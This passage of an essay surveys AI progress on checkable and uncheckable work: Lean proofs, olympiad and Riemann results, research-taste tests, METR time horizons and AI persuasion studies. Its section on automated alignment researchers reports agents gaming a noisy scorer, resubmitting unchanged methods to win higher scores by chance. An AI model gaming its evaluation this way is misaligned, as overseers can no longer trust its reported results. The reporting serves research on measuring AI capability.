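theorem even_sum (m n : ℕ) (hm : Even m) (hn : Even n) : Even (m + n) := by
  obtain ⟨r, hr⟩ := hm
  obtain ⟨s, hs⟩ := hn
  exact ⟨r + s, by omega⟩
```

The first line states the theorem for two natural numbers, m and n, and names the assumptions that both are even. In Lean's mathematical library, a number is even if it equals some number added to itself. The next two lines therefore name the halves, r and s. The last line gives r + s as half of m + n and calls a routine named omega to do the remaining arithmetic. If it gave r + 1 instead, Lean would reject the proof.

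Choosing r + s is the only creative step, and the options are unlimited because the author could have typed any expression there. Routines like omega can be complicated and even contain errors without making the result unsafe, because they have to produce a detailed proof, which a small core program, the kernel, then checks.

Lean does not check whether the formal statement means what its author intended. Someone who defines "even" wrongly can get a valid proof of the wrong theorem. People still have to check the definitions and the statement, but these are usually much shorter than the proof.

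Language models work well with such a checker. The model proposes a step or a whole proof, and Lean accepts it or returns an error message, which the model can use in its next attempt. AlphaGo divided the work in the same way, with the rules of Go in the place of Lean.

### From school problems to the Riemann hypothesis

DeepMind's AlphaProof applied the method of AlphaZero, which had learned to play Go, to proving theorems in Lean. A language model translated about a million written problems into formal statements, and AlphaProof trained by trying to prove or disprove them. Mistranslations did little harm because AlphaProof could still train on the resulting statements.

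In July 2024 AlphaProof and a geometry program, AlphaGeometry 2, attempted that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students with six problems worth seven points each. They solved four problems and scored 28 points, one short of a gold medal. People had first translated the problems into formal language, and some solutions took up to three days, whereas students get two sessions of four and a half hours.

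A year later, experimental language models from Google and OpenAI each solved five problems, enough for gold. They worked within the students' time limit and wrote their proofs in ordinary language, without Lean. *Rethinking Verifiability* guesses that the companies trained these models by having another model compare their proofs with experts' solutions. The startup Harmonic reached the same score that summer with proofs in Lean, so gold was possible with or without a formal checker.

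This was earlier than some well-informed people had expected. In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (2022), the alignment researcher Paul Christiano gave an 8% chance that AI would win gold by 2025. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who expected more abrupt progress, gave at least 16%.

In July 2026 the Chinese companies Huawei and Xiaohongshu announced perfect scores, as AFP reported in *AI catches up with humans to score 100 at top maths contest*. The best scores in the three years were 28, 35 and 42, a gain of one problem a year. The gain looks steady, but 42 is the maximum, so the scale could not measure any improvement beyond that.

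On 6 October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, containing solutions to, or progress on, 372 mathematics problems. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (2026), the model had received about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt, so it solved or made progress on about 9% of them. The Xena Project, which promotes formal proof among mathematicians, reported in *...and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) that about 45% of the papers came with computer-checkable proof code.

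So roughly 400 of the manuscripts had no formal proof attached. This shows that the model could often write up a result without a formal proof of that result. It doesn't show that more than half of the gain needed no formal checker, because the 45% describes finished papers, and the model may have learned from checkable problems long before it wrote any of them. Some papers may also lack code because Lean's library does not yet contain the definitions they need.

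Even an informal proof is easier to check than most research, because an expert can test each step without running an experiment. But experts are slow, and reading 400 manuscripts would take them a long time. OpenAI withdrew three papers the day after posting them because of a sign error (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, 2026), which is a kind of mistake that Lean is very good at catching.

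In November, Anthropic's model Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpoge proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the function that governs how prime numbers are distributed. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI #196* that the Lean proof was initially 17.4 million lines long. At one line a second, a person would need about 600 eight-hour days to read it, so a formal checker was close to indispensable. Anthropic then used Claude to shorten the proof to 76,000 lines, which would take less than three days to read at the same speed. Shortening a proof is an ideal task by Wei's conditions, because Lean confirms that the new version still works and the number of lines gives a continuous score.

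Other results that autumn relied on human checking. Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song published a fast algorithm for finding the cheapest way to connect a network, a problem that had been open for decades. In an account quoted in Scott Aaronson's *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026), they say that AI supplied the main ideas, which they verified, simplified and clarified.

AI therefore went from just below a gold medal in a school competition to one of the most famous problems in mathematics in 28 months. Chess programs took four or five decades to go from human beginner to champion. The comparison favors the mathematical systems, which started with general language models and a tested training method, but nothing in the history of chess suggested progress could be this fast.

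People still chose the problems. Mathematicians had already judged these problems worth solving, and OpenAI's model received its 4,000 problems ready-made. Lean can confirm that a theorem is true, but it can't test whether the theorem is interesting.

### Work with no quick checker

*TastyBench* defines research taste as the intuitions and good judgement that guide a researcher's decisions. These decisions include which question to ask, which experiment to run first and when to give up.

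METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, included such work in its November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues). In one task, models had to design new AI evaluations that METR's researchers could use, and METR's staff scored the designs. METR rated recent models such as Anthropic's Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on this task, and models from a year earlier "clearly below the bar". In another task, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

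Press accounts of the evaluation task were bleaker. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reported that METR's employees considered none of the AI designs useful, and *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reported that none was good enough to use. Both also quoted METR's "borderline" rating, which fits poorly with complete failure. METR's own wording is the better guide, and it describes clear improvement within a year, to a level close to the threshold.

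Progress in judgement is much harder to measure than progress on checkable tasks, where the length of the tasks that models can finish has been doubling every few months. METR has only a few judgement tasks, and Matt Putz, who works there, told MIT Technology Review that such tasks are "much harder to study, and especially to quantify".

A study from Anthropic gives a number, although an imprecise one. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, tested whether models prefer the same AI safety research proposals as experienced researchers. They made the test in several steps:

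1. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote proposals in response to research questions, many of which came from real projects.
2. Four researchers scored each group of proposals from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs, and revised their scores.
3. Baig and colleagues kept scores that a researcher had given with strong confidence after discussion, and formed pairs of proposals whose scores differed by at least two points.

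This left 92 pairs. To estimate how well people would do, Baig and colleagues compared the labels with scores from the two researchers in the other discussion. The scores matched the labels 77% of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, matched them 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

The steps were necessary because researchers often disagree, sometimes about whether a technique would work and sometimes because one of them has misread the proposal. Before discussion, their estimated agreement was 53%, barely better than chance. Discussion and the confidence filter raised it to 68%, and the two-point gap raised it to 77%. The 77% therefore describes agreement on fairly clear cases.

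The models' scores have a margin of error of about ten percentage points, so Fable 5 may be only slightly better than chance, and it was statistically indistinguishable from almost every other model. Fable 5 did better, at 69%, on the 74 pairs that compared answers to different research questions. If those 74 were among the 92, it got only about four of the other 18 right. Baig and colleagues suggest that models do worse when comparing two answers to the same question because they pay too much attention to how directly each one answers it. A specific flaw like that would be easier to fix than a general lack of judgement.

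Newer models have shown no visible improvement on TASTE so far, even in a year when AI advanced as far as the Riemann hypothesis. In a November rerun, described in Sarah Wang's *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE* (2026), two newer models scored near chance and one scored below it. The test has too few pairs for a below-chance score to show that a model has become worse.

*IdeaTaste* (2026) reached a similar conclusion by comparing models' own proposals for AI research with the ideas in human papers. Reviewers thought the proposals with no human counterpart were the least likely to succeed, which suggests that these were weaker ideas rather than opportunities people had overlooked. Neither newer models nor more background material closed the gap. The reviewers were fallible, and in one comparison they rated a real 2026 paper below two AI proposals and guessed that an AI had written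 it.

### Research that agents can score

Results look very different when research can be scored. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents try to reduce ten known faults of language models, such as deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). For each fault, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read earlier work, proposed a training method, trained a small model for about half an hour on one chip, received a score, and tried again.

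The score came from three to five benchmarks for each fault. For each benchmark, the researchers calculated how much of the possible improvement a method achieved:

(score − baseline) / (1 − baseline)

A model that improves from 0.6 to 0.8 on a benchmark has closed half the gap to a perfect score. The agents tried to maximise the geometric mean of the fractions closed on each benchmark. For three benchmarks, this is the cube root of the product, so fractions of 50%, 40% and 20% give 34%. A single zero makes the whole score zero, so a method had to help on every benchmark. Methods that damaged the model's general abilities did not count.

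For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety each had up to eight hours to develop a method for one of seven faults. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. It also reduced the faults on a benchmark the agents had never seen and on larger models.

The researchers had to submit their ideas without testing them, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 scored attempts and so partly reflected some luck. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that this is not a direct comparison. People who could also run 150 experiments might well have won.

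But the unevenness makes the result useful here. The agents could test so many methods that they did not need to know in advance which one was good. Deep Blue likewise made up for middling judgement by searching a huge number of positions. The agents' ideas were not especially varied either. On sycophancy, 98% of their methods used the same basic approach. The 30 runs that Chen and colleagues started from human ideas did no better than 30 in which the agents chose their own direction.

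The agents also exploited noise in the scores. Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In 26 of these, an agent resubmitted an unchanged method to try to get a higher score by chance, and one such attempt reached the top three. When scores are noisy, an agent can raise its best score by resubmitting as well as by improving its method.

This study's results are consistent with those of TASTE. Both concern AI safety research and tested models of the same generation from the same company. Agents made progress when an experiment took half an hour and produced a number, but models performed close to chance when judging a proposal without running it. The agents' advantage therefore does not extend to faults nobody has learned to measure, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge.

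### Can models learn to grade?

AI may improve at judging research as it has at mathematics if language models can provide the reliable checking that research judgement lacks. A model that grades proposals as well as an expert could grade millions of them, and another model could train on those grades.

This has already worked for proofs written in ordinary language. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes a model that learned to grade such proofs from experts' marks. A second model then trained on its grades and reached gold-medal level on the 2025 olympiad problems. Chen and colleagues also had success with grading by models. In one experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8. Sonnet 5 was guided by Petri, a tool in which language models stage difficult conversations and grade the responses. The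 resulting model scored 65%, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released after its full alignment training.

The best evidence that models can grade research ideas comes from *InsightPro* (2026). Three experts and several models scored 72 ideas on qualities such as novelty and importance. GPT-6 Astra's scores correlated with the experts' at 0.59, while the experts' scores correlated with one another at 0.57. More capable models' scores were closer to the experts', and the weakest model's correlation was 0.43.

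This seems to contradict TASTE, but the two tests differ. The ideas in *InsightPro* came from six systems, and nobody rewrote them in a common format, so experts and models may both have given higher marks to the systems that wrote more polished text. In TASTE, one model wrote all the proposals in much the same way, which removes most of the differences in polish. Matching experts' scores is also a modest achievement when the experts agree only moderately with one another.

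*LLM's Verification Problem* raises the more basic doubt that, if checking is nearly as hard as solving, a second model has no obvious advantage over the first and its approval adds little. Models may also make the same mistakes. In *Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery* (2026), two human annotators labelled 90 items about research questions in astronomy. Their agreement was 0.17, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement. Agreement between two leading models from different companies was 0.60, and every pair of models agreed more closely than any model did with a person. A developer who saw only the models' agreement would think the grades were far more reliable than they were.

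Waiting for results avoids this problem, because researchers can then label the original idea by how the project turned out. *The Tasteful Agent* (2026) tests choices that arise in long tasks. Once human reviewers had learned the outcomes, 170 of their 172 clear judgements matched the benchmark's labels. Jiaxin Wen and colleagues, in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025), trained a model on about 6,000 pairs of research ideas whose results were known. On new pairs in language research, it picked the better idea 64% of the time, compared with 49% for human experts. Leading models without this training did no better than chance.

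That last result makes the poor scores on TASTE look less permanent. Models may score poorly because nobody has yet trained them on enough good examples of judgement. Wen's method, however, depends on thousands of finished experiments with clear winners. AI research produces those quickly, but a proposal for reducing the risks of systems that do not yet exist may take years to prove right or wrong, so labels for such work will accumulate slowly however capable the models become.

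## Long tasks and errors that multiply

The agents that reduced faults in small models got a score after every half-hour training run. Many useful tasks, such as building a large program, give no clear result for days, during which an agent has to choose hundreds of actions. There are good reasons to expect machines to master such work late.

Long tasks are hard partly because the number of possible action sequences multiplies with each step. An agent with ten sensible actions at each of 100 steps faces 10^100 possible sequences, far too many for brute-force search. The result also arrives late. A failure after 100 steps does not show which step caused it, and a model that gets each result after hours learns from far fewer attempts than one that gets it after a second. AlphaGo overcame both problems with learned judgement and millions of self-play games.

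Small errors can do more damage outside games. A slightly weak Go move usually loses a few points and leaves the game undecided, but one wrong line of code can stop a program from working.

### The arithmetic of small errors

Suppose each step of a task succeeds with probability p, and a single failure ruins everything. The chance of completing n steps is then p^n:

| Reliability per step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
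|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, applied this argument to language models in talks in 2023. A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. If each token has probability e of taking the answer outside the set of correct answers, and the model cannot recover, an answer of n tokens is correct with probability (1 − e)^n. With an error rate of one in a thousand, a program of 5,000 tokens would be correct less than 1% of the time. LeCun thought nobody could fix this without a major redesign.

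The philosopher Toby Ord proposed a version based on time in *Is there a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* (2025). In his model, an agent has a constant chance of failing for every minute that the task would take a person. Its success rate on a task of length t is

2^(−t/h)

where h is the agent's half-life, the length at which it succeeds half the time. The model makes definite predictions about reliability. An agent should reach 80% success on tasks about a third as long as its half-life, and 99% on tasks about a seventieth as long. With a half-life of one hour, it could complete tasks of only 52 seconds 99% of the time.

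At 99% reliability per step, an agent has an even chance of completing 69 steps, and at 99.9% it has an even chance of completing 693. An improvement of 0.9 percentage points therefore makes the feasible task ten times longer. So compounding errors are a reason to expect that agents will manage long tasks late, but will progress rapidly once their reliability is high.

### When agents repair their mistakes

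The usual reply to LeCun is that most mistakes don't ruin a task. A programmer who writes a wrong line can run the program, see an error message and correct the line, and so can an agent. If an agent makes an error on a fraction e of steps and repairs a share c of those errors, only e(1 − c) of its steps do lasting damage. An agent that errs on 1% of steps but repairs nine errors in ten is as good as one that errs on 0.1% and repairs none, so it moves down a row in the table.

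In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, Kwa and colleagues (2025) credit much of the recent progress to greater reliability and better adaptation to mistakes. That supports the reply, at least for software. But mistakes in software are unusually easy to repair, because an agent can quickly check its latest step by running the program, whereas it gets no error message when it writes a misleading paragraph in a report.

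### How METR measures a time horizon

Kwa and colleagues work at METR, which also tested models on judgement tasks. They introduced a measure called the time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that an AI completes with a given success rate. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure:

1. Skilled professionals attempt each task under timed conditions. METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so if one person needs one hour and another needs four, the task counts as two hours. Where METR has no reliable timing, it mostly uses an expert's estimate.
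2. An AI agent attempts each task several times, and a program usually marks each attempt as a pass or a fail.
3. METR fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that relates the agent's success rate to the task's human length.
4. The length at which the curve crosses 50% is the 50% time horizon, and the length at which it crosses 80% is the 80% time horizon.

The curve has the form

success rate = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

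where t is the human time, h is the 50% horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon is h × (1/4)^(1/β). If h is two hours and β is 1, the agent should complete 80% of half-hour tasks, 50% of two-hour tasks and 20% of eight-hour tasks.

A two-hour horizon refers to how long the tasks take people, and agents are typically several times faster on the tasks they complete. The people METR times come to each task with little background, much like a new hire, so a two-hour horizon does not mean that the agent can replace two hours of an employee's work. The tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and have clear instructions and criteria for success.

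METR's results also test Ord's model. OpenAI's GPT-5 had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes when METR first measured it. METR runs each task about six times. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. If it had faced the same risk of failure every minute, it would have succeeded all six times on at most 7% of these tasks and failed all six times on at most 5%. Its failures must have depended much more on which task it faced than on accumulated bad luck.

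Ord's model might still describe the average over many tasks, but in at least one case it fits that poorly too. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had a 50% horizon of about 12 hours and an 80% horizon of a little over one hour, while Ord's model would predict nearly four. Its success rate fell more gradually with task length than a constant failure rate implies. This could be because Claude repaired some of its errors, or because there were both easy and hard tasks at every length.

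### From four minutes to twelve hours

In March 2025 Kwa and colleagues reported that the best models had a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes, meaning they could complete tasks that take skilled people that long about half the time. GPT-2, released in 2019, had a horizon of about two seconds. The horizon had doubled roughly every seven months since then.

METR revised the measurements in January 2026. It increased the number of tasks from 170 to 228 and the number lasting at least eight hours from 14 to 31. The table gives the revised estimates for five models and METR's later estimate for Opus 4.6:

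| Model | Released | 50% horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1.8 hours |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |

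On the new set of tasks, the long-run doubling time stayed at about seven months, but the doubling time since 2023 was 131 days, compared with 165 days on the older set. Counting only models since 2024, it was 89 days. Part of the apparent acceleration came from the change of tasks, which lowered the estimates for GPT-4 and raised those for recent models.

In November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues updated the measurements again. According to Newsroom America, the new set includes tasks that would take people far longer than those in the original, along with more open-ended ones. The reported doubling time is 3.6 months.

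At that rate, the horizon grows about tenfold a year. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), another version of Kwa and colleagues' paper, extended the earlier trend and found that the horizon would reach one working month (167 hours) between mid-2028 and mid-2031. If the horizon instead doubles every 3.6 months from Opus 4.6's 12 hours, it would reach that length in the spring of 2027.

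### Running out of long tasks

The confidence interval for Opus 4.6 is so wide because METR had too few tasks that the model failed. To estimate the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, METR needs plenty of tasks both shorter and longer than that. None of the tasks in the January set was longer than 30 hours, and few came close. In May 2026, when METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with those tasks.

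Near the top of the range, the estimate depends heavily on the assumed shape of the curve. METR (2026) showed this by refitting Opus 4.6's results as if it had passed every task under 15 minutes. The change improved the model's record but lowered its 50% horizon from 12 hours to 9. The model had failed a few very easy tasks, and fitting those failures required a logistic curve with a gentler slope, which pushed the 50% point further out. Counting them as passes made the curve steeper and brought the 50% point back in.

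The choice of tasks mattered more. METR keeps most of its tasks private so that models cannot train on them. On the private tasks alone, Opus 4.6's horizon was 7 hours 11 minutes. The difference between this and the estimate from all tasks came almost entirely from a handful of public machine learning research tasks on which Opus 4.6 did exceptionally well. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and METR judged the scores legitimate.

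These numbers affect whether Opus 4.6 was a jump. Its predecessor, released two and a half months earlier, had a horizon of 5.3 hours. If horizons double every 131 days, the next model should have reached about eight hours. Twelve hours is two or three months ahead of that trend, while 7 hours 11 minutes is slightly behind it, so whether the model looks early or late depends on a few tasks.

### A forecast that aged badly

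On 14 January 2026 the AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra predicted what the best 50% horizon would be at the end of the year. Her median was 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of about 15 hours and an 80th of about 40. The long-run trend implied a little under 20 hours, but she went higher because progress might have sped up, as she explains in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026).

Opus 4.6 came out about three weeks later. By 5 March, Cotra had joined METR and thought her forecast was much too conservative. She guessed that the horizon would pass 100 hours by the end of the year. She did not take the 12-hour estimate literally, and gave more weight to the fact that Opus 4.6 had solved, at least once, 14 of the 19 software tasks in METR's set that should take a person over eight hours. She found it implausible that agents would still fail half of all 24-hour tasks after ten more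 months of progress.

Her new guess was less bold than it sounds. Twelve hours in early February becomes about 100 hours by the end of December if it doubles every 3.6 months. Her January forecast had allowed for only slightly more than two doublings in a year.

Others had expected too much progress. ryan_greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, wrote that there had been reasonably good arguments for expecting an eight-hour horizon by August 2025. GPT-5 reached less than half that. He concluded that progress had been somewhat faster than the historical rate but without very large jumps, even though companies had greatly expanded reinforcement learning.

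Cotra also questioned whether compounding errors remain a serious problem for very long tasks. One person debugging a program for an hour has to keep the whole problem in mind, so splitting the work among several people would not help. A project that takes months can usually be split into parts. Suppose a project has ten parts and an agent has a 50% chance of completing each. Without checks between the parts, it completes the whole project about once in 1,000 attempts. If a reliable test detects each failure and the agent can try each part up to seven times, it completes the project 92% of the time.

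Agents had already written a C compiler and a web browser, projects that would take a person weeks or months, though the results were imperfect. Both have precise specifications, which make the parts easier to define and test. Cotra doubted that splitting up the work would fully succeed for other projects, since dividing a six-month project cleanly enough might itself take two months. That seems right, so the difficulty of very long tasks may depend more on planning and checking than on the number of steps.

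### Is human time a good ruler?

The weakest part of METR's method is the human timings. In the January set, people had timed only 5 of the 31 tasks that were listed as taking at least eight hours, and the lengths of the other 26 were estimates. METR found that about 80% of such estimates were within a factor of four of the true length. Overestimated tasks are also overrepresented among those with the longest listed times, which inflates the horizons of the best models. By METR's very rough calculation, correcting for this might lower those horizons by about 30%, but the reduction could be anywhere from nothing to 60%.

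Another correction, however, raises the time horizons. METR averages only successful human attempts, which makes difficult tasks look shorter than they are. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that counting the failed attempts raises horizons by 28% to 47%.

Errors like these have much less effect on the doubling time. If METR had overestimated the length of every task by a factor of two, every model's horizon would be twice as long as it should be, but the rate of growth would be unchanged. In ErnestScribbler's variations, the doubling time changed by less than 10%. An error that grows with task length could distort the doubling time more. For example, if METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled people, it would have underestimated the length of those tasks relative to the easy ones. ErnestScribbler could not test for that without more data from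 METR.

A small set of tasks may also reward narrow training. *How to game the METR plot* pointed out that only 14 tasks covered the range of lengths that mattered for the best models at the time, and that many of the longer ones came from cybersecurity contests. A company could raise its score by training on such contests. But horizons have also grown in other subjects. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) found horizons of 50 to 200 minutes in science questions, contest mathematics and programming, with doubling times of two to six months. A program can check the answers in all of these subjects.

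METR's curve assumes that equal ratios of human time are equal steps in difficulty for AI, so that going from 3 minutes to 30 is as big a step as going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, dropped this assumption and estimated the difficulty of 228 tasks from the results of 26 AI systems. Difficulty hardly increased between 2 and 30 minutes, but elsewhere it rose almost linearly with the logarithm of human time. The step from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much smaller than the step from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

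This makes some of the progress between GPT-4 in 2023 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in early 2025 less impressive, since that is when models crossed the easy stretch. It does not explain away the growth from one hour to 12 in the following year, which took place on the part of the scale where longer tasks are harder.

### Shorter horizons on real work

The most serious criticism is that METR's tasks are too tidy. METR agrees that they are "cleaner" than most paid work, and found that agents do substantially worse when people judge the whole result than when automated tests score it. Code can pass every test and still be so badly organised that nobody would want to use it.

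*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares METR's trend with data from inside two AI companies. METR had not measured all the relevant models, so Naam used METR horizons estimated from the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines many benchmarks. At 80% success, these estimates were 33 times as long as the horizon OpenAI found for the same models on its own employees' work. For Google's models, the ratio was 41.

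For the best models available on 1 September 2026, the converted estimate was 26.7 hours at 80% success. According to Naam, this is 133 times OpenAI's internal figure and 177 times Google's, which puts those figures at about 12 and 9 minutes. He also found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly from June to October than the forecasts implied.

OpenAI's public statements sound more optimistic. In September it announced in *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026) that it had built an "automated research intern" that could do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. In November it published *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), which also covers where the agents' performance remains uneven. Using OpenAI's figures, Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*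 that agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without human help. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex programming tasks for inference, the process of running a trained model.

These claims are compatible, because an agent can complete some tasks that take days and still fail at half of those that take three hours. The 46% also shows how much Naam's result depends on the 80% threshold. At 50% success, OpenAI's agents had a horizon of roughly two to four hours on real work, at least ten times their 12-minute horizon at 80%. Ord's model predicts a ratio of about three. The agents' success depended heavily on the kind of task, so shortening the task did not make them reliable.

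Naam discusses the objection that some of the tasks may be impossible. This objection is strong at a high threshold. If a fifth of employees' requests to agents are too vague to complete or rest on a mistake, even a perfect agent could complete at most 80% of them. METR removes broken tasks from its set, but nobody does this for ordinary work. Employees also give agents harder work as the agents improve, as OpenAI reported in September. This could keep the measured horizon short despite the improvement.

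Still, these objections probably don't account for a 33-fold gap, and other evidence points the same way. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's work. None of them, including the two with the highest scores on Epoch's own index, met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. Naam is right that nobody should read a METR horizon as the length of job an AI can do in an office. But his title overstates the case, because the charts measure progress on well-specified software tasks, and that progress has been very fast.

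Comparable data from Anthropic would help, because its models have often led METR's measurements. METR examined the company's internal evidence for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

### Late, but on a steady curve

AI models became able to do long tasks later than they gained other skills. GPT-4 could pass many professional exams in 2023, when its time horizon on METR's tasks was under four minutes. But models could do long tasks much earlier than LeCun's argument implied, and without the redesign he thought necessary.

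METR's time horizon has grown exponentially, and the growth rate has increased since 2023, but the measure shows no large jump. A model that arrives two or three months ahead of the trend is a small surprise. AI Impacts' ten-year threshold for a discontinuity is too high to be useful here, because ten years of doubling every 131 days would multiply the horizon by about 250 million.

Steady exponential growth in the time horizon can still feel sudden to someone who needs a particular kind of task done, but the average success rate at any one task length changes fairly slowly. With β at 1, an agent completes 20% of eight-hour tasks when its horizon is 2 hours and 80% when its horizon is 32 hours. Going from 20% to 80% takes four doublings of the horizon, or about 17 months at 131 days each. With a curve as gentle as Opus 4.6's, it would take about two and a half years.

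Success rates on individual tasks can change much faster. In one of METR's public tasks, the agent has to improve a small chat model with reinforcement learning. Opus 4.5 failed every attempt, and Opus 4.6, two and a half months later, succeeded every time. The average rises smoothly partly because this switch happens at different times for different tasks. A forecaster can therefore extend METR's curve to estimate how many day-long software tasks AI will complete next year, but the curve is little help in predicting when AI will succeed at a particular one.

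## Persuasion and success that only people can judge

A program can score most of METR's tasks, but researchers can only learn whether an argument has changed someone's mind by asking that person.

Persuasion shares most of the features that held machines back in games. A speaker can say an unlimited number of things. The speaker cannot see the listener's beliefs, just as a Stratego player cannot see the ranks of the opponent's pieces, and nobody can list all the beliefs a listener might hold. No rule specifies how the listener will reply, so unlike AlphaGo Zero, a program learning to persuade has no exact simulator to practise with. A second language model could play the listener, but a program trained that way might learn to persuade only language models.

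The feedback is also slow and noisy. Suppose two persuaders each hold n conversations, and listeners' opinions afterwards, on a scale from 0 to 100, vary with a standard deviation of s. The difference between the persuaders' average results then has a standard error of

s × √(2/n)

If s is 20, n must reach 800 for a true difference of two points to be twice the standard error. Comparing just two persuaders therefore takes 1,600 conversations, which at nine minutes each is 240 hours of people's time. AlphaGo Zero, by contrast, got an exact result from each of its millions of games.

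The games and Wei's verifier's law both suggest that persuasion should arrive late. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, predicted the opposite in October 2023. He expected AI to be capable of "superhuman persuasion" well before it was superhuman at general intelligence (Lee, 2023, *ChatGPT chief warns of some 'superhuman' skills AI could develop*), but he gave no date and did not define the term. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Persuasion Tools* had earlier suggested a reason to expect rapid progress. Some strategies work only after much refinement on a particular kind of listener, and no person has the time or data for that, but an AI could draw on millions of conversations.

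### Level with people

Early experiments found AI about as persuasive as people. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined seven studies with 17,422 participants. It measured the difference between AI and human persuaders with Hedges' g, which divides the gap between the two groups' averages by the standard deviation of individual results. The combined value was 0.02, statistically indistinguishable from zero.

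That average combines very different experiments. The models ranged from GPT-3 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and some wrote a single message while others held a conversation. Chance explained only about a quarter of the variation between the results. Hölbling and colleagues found that the model, format and topic together accounted for most of the rest, but three factors can fit only twelve estimates well by luck. The average therefore cannot show whether newer models had already pulled ahead.

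Increasing model size did not seem a promising way to make AI more persuasive, at least in single messages. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of a log scaling law for political persuasion*, had 24 models write 720 short messages on ten US political issues and tested them in an experiment with 25,982 people. A message from a model of average size moved opinion by 5.8 points. The effect rose by 1.26 points for each unit of the natural logarithm of the model's size, so each doubling added about 0.9 points. Going from 100 billion to 200 billion parameters therefore added no more than going from 1 billion to 2 billion.

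In direct comparisons, the largest models, Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4 Turbo, were not significantly more persuasive than a model with 7 billion parameters. The only feature of a model that reliably predicted its persuasiveness was whether its messages were coherent, stayed on topic and argued for the assigned side. The best models already did this perfectly, so the researchers expected larger models to be only slightly more persuasive. The published version, *Scaling language model size yields diminishing returns for single-message political persuasion*, limits this conclusion to single messages by models not trained to persuade.

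### What made conversations persuasive

Several of the same researchers then tested conversations and persuasion training. In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had 19 models talk with 76,977 British adults about 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement before and after a conversation of two to ten turns. A conversation with GPT-4o moved opinion 41% more than a 200-word message from the same model, and for GPT-4.5 the difference was 52%.

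The researchers compared several ways of making a model more persuasive:

| Change | Extra movement in opinion, in points |
|---|---|
| Ten times as much computation in the model's initial training | 1.6 |
| March 2025 version of GPT-4o instead of August 2024 version | 3.5 |
| Telling the model to use facts and evidence | 2.3 |
| Choosing replies with a reward model, open models | 2.3 |
| Choosing replies with a reward model, leading commercial models | 0.6 |
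| Training on earlier persuasive conversations | 0.3 (not significant) |
| Tailoring arguments to the individual | 0.4 |

The two versions of GPT-4o were thought to be the same size, but they differed in post-training, the training that shapes a model's behaviour after it has learned to predict text. That difference had a larger effect than the researchers would expect from a hundredfold increase in computation.

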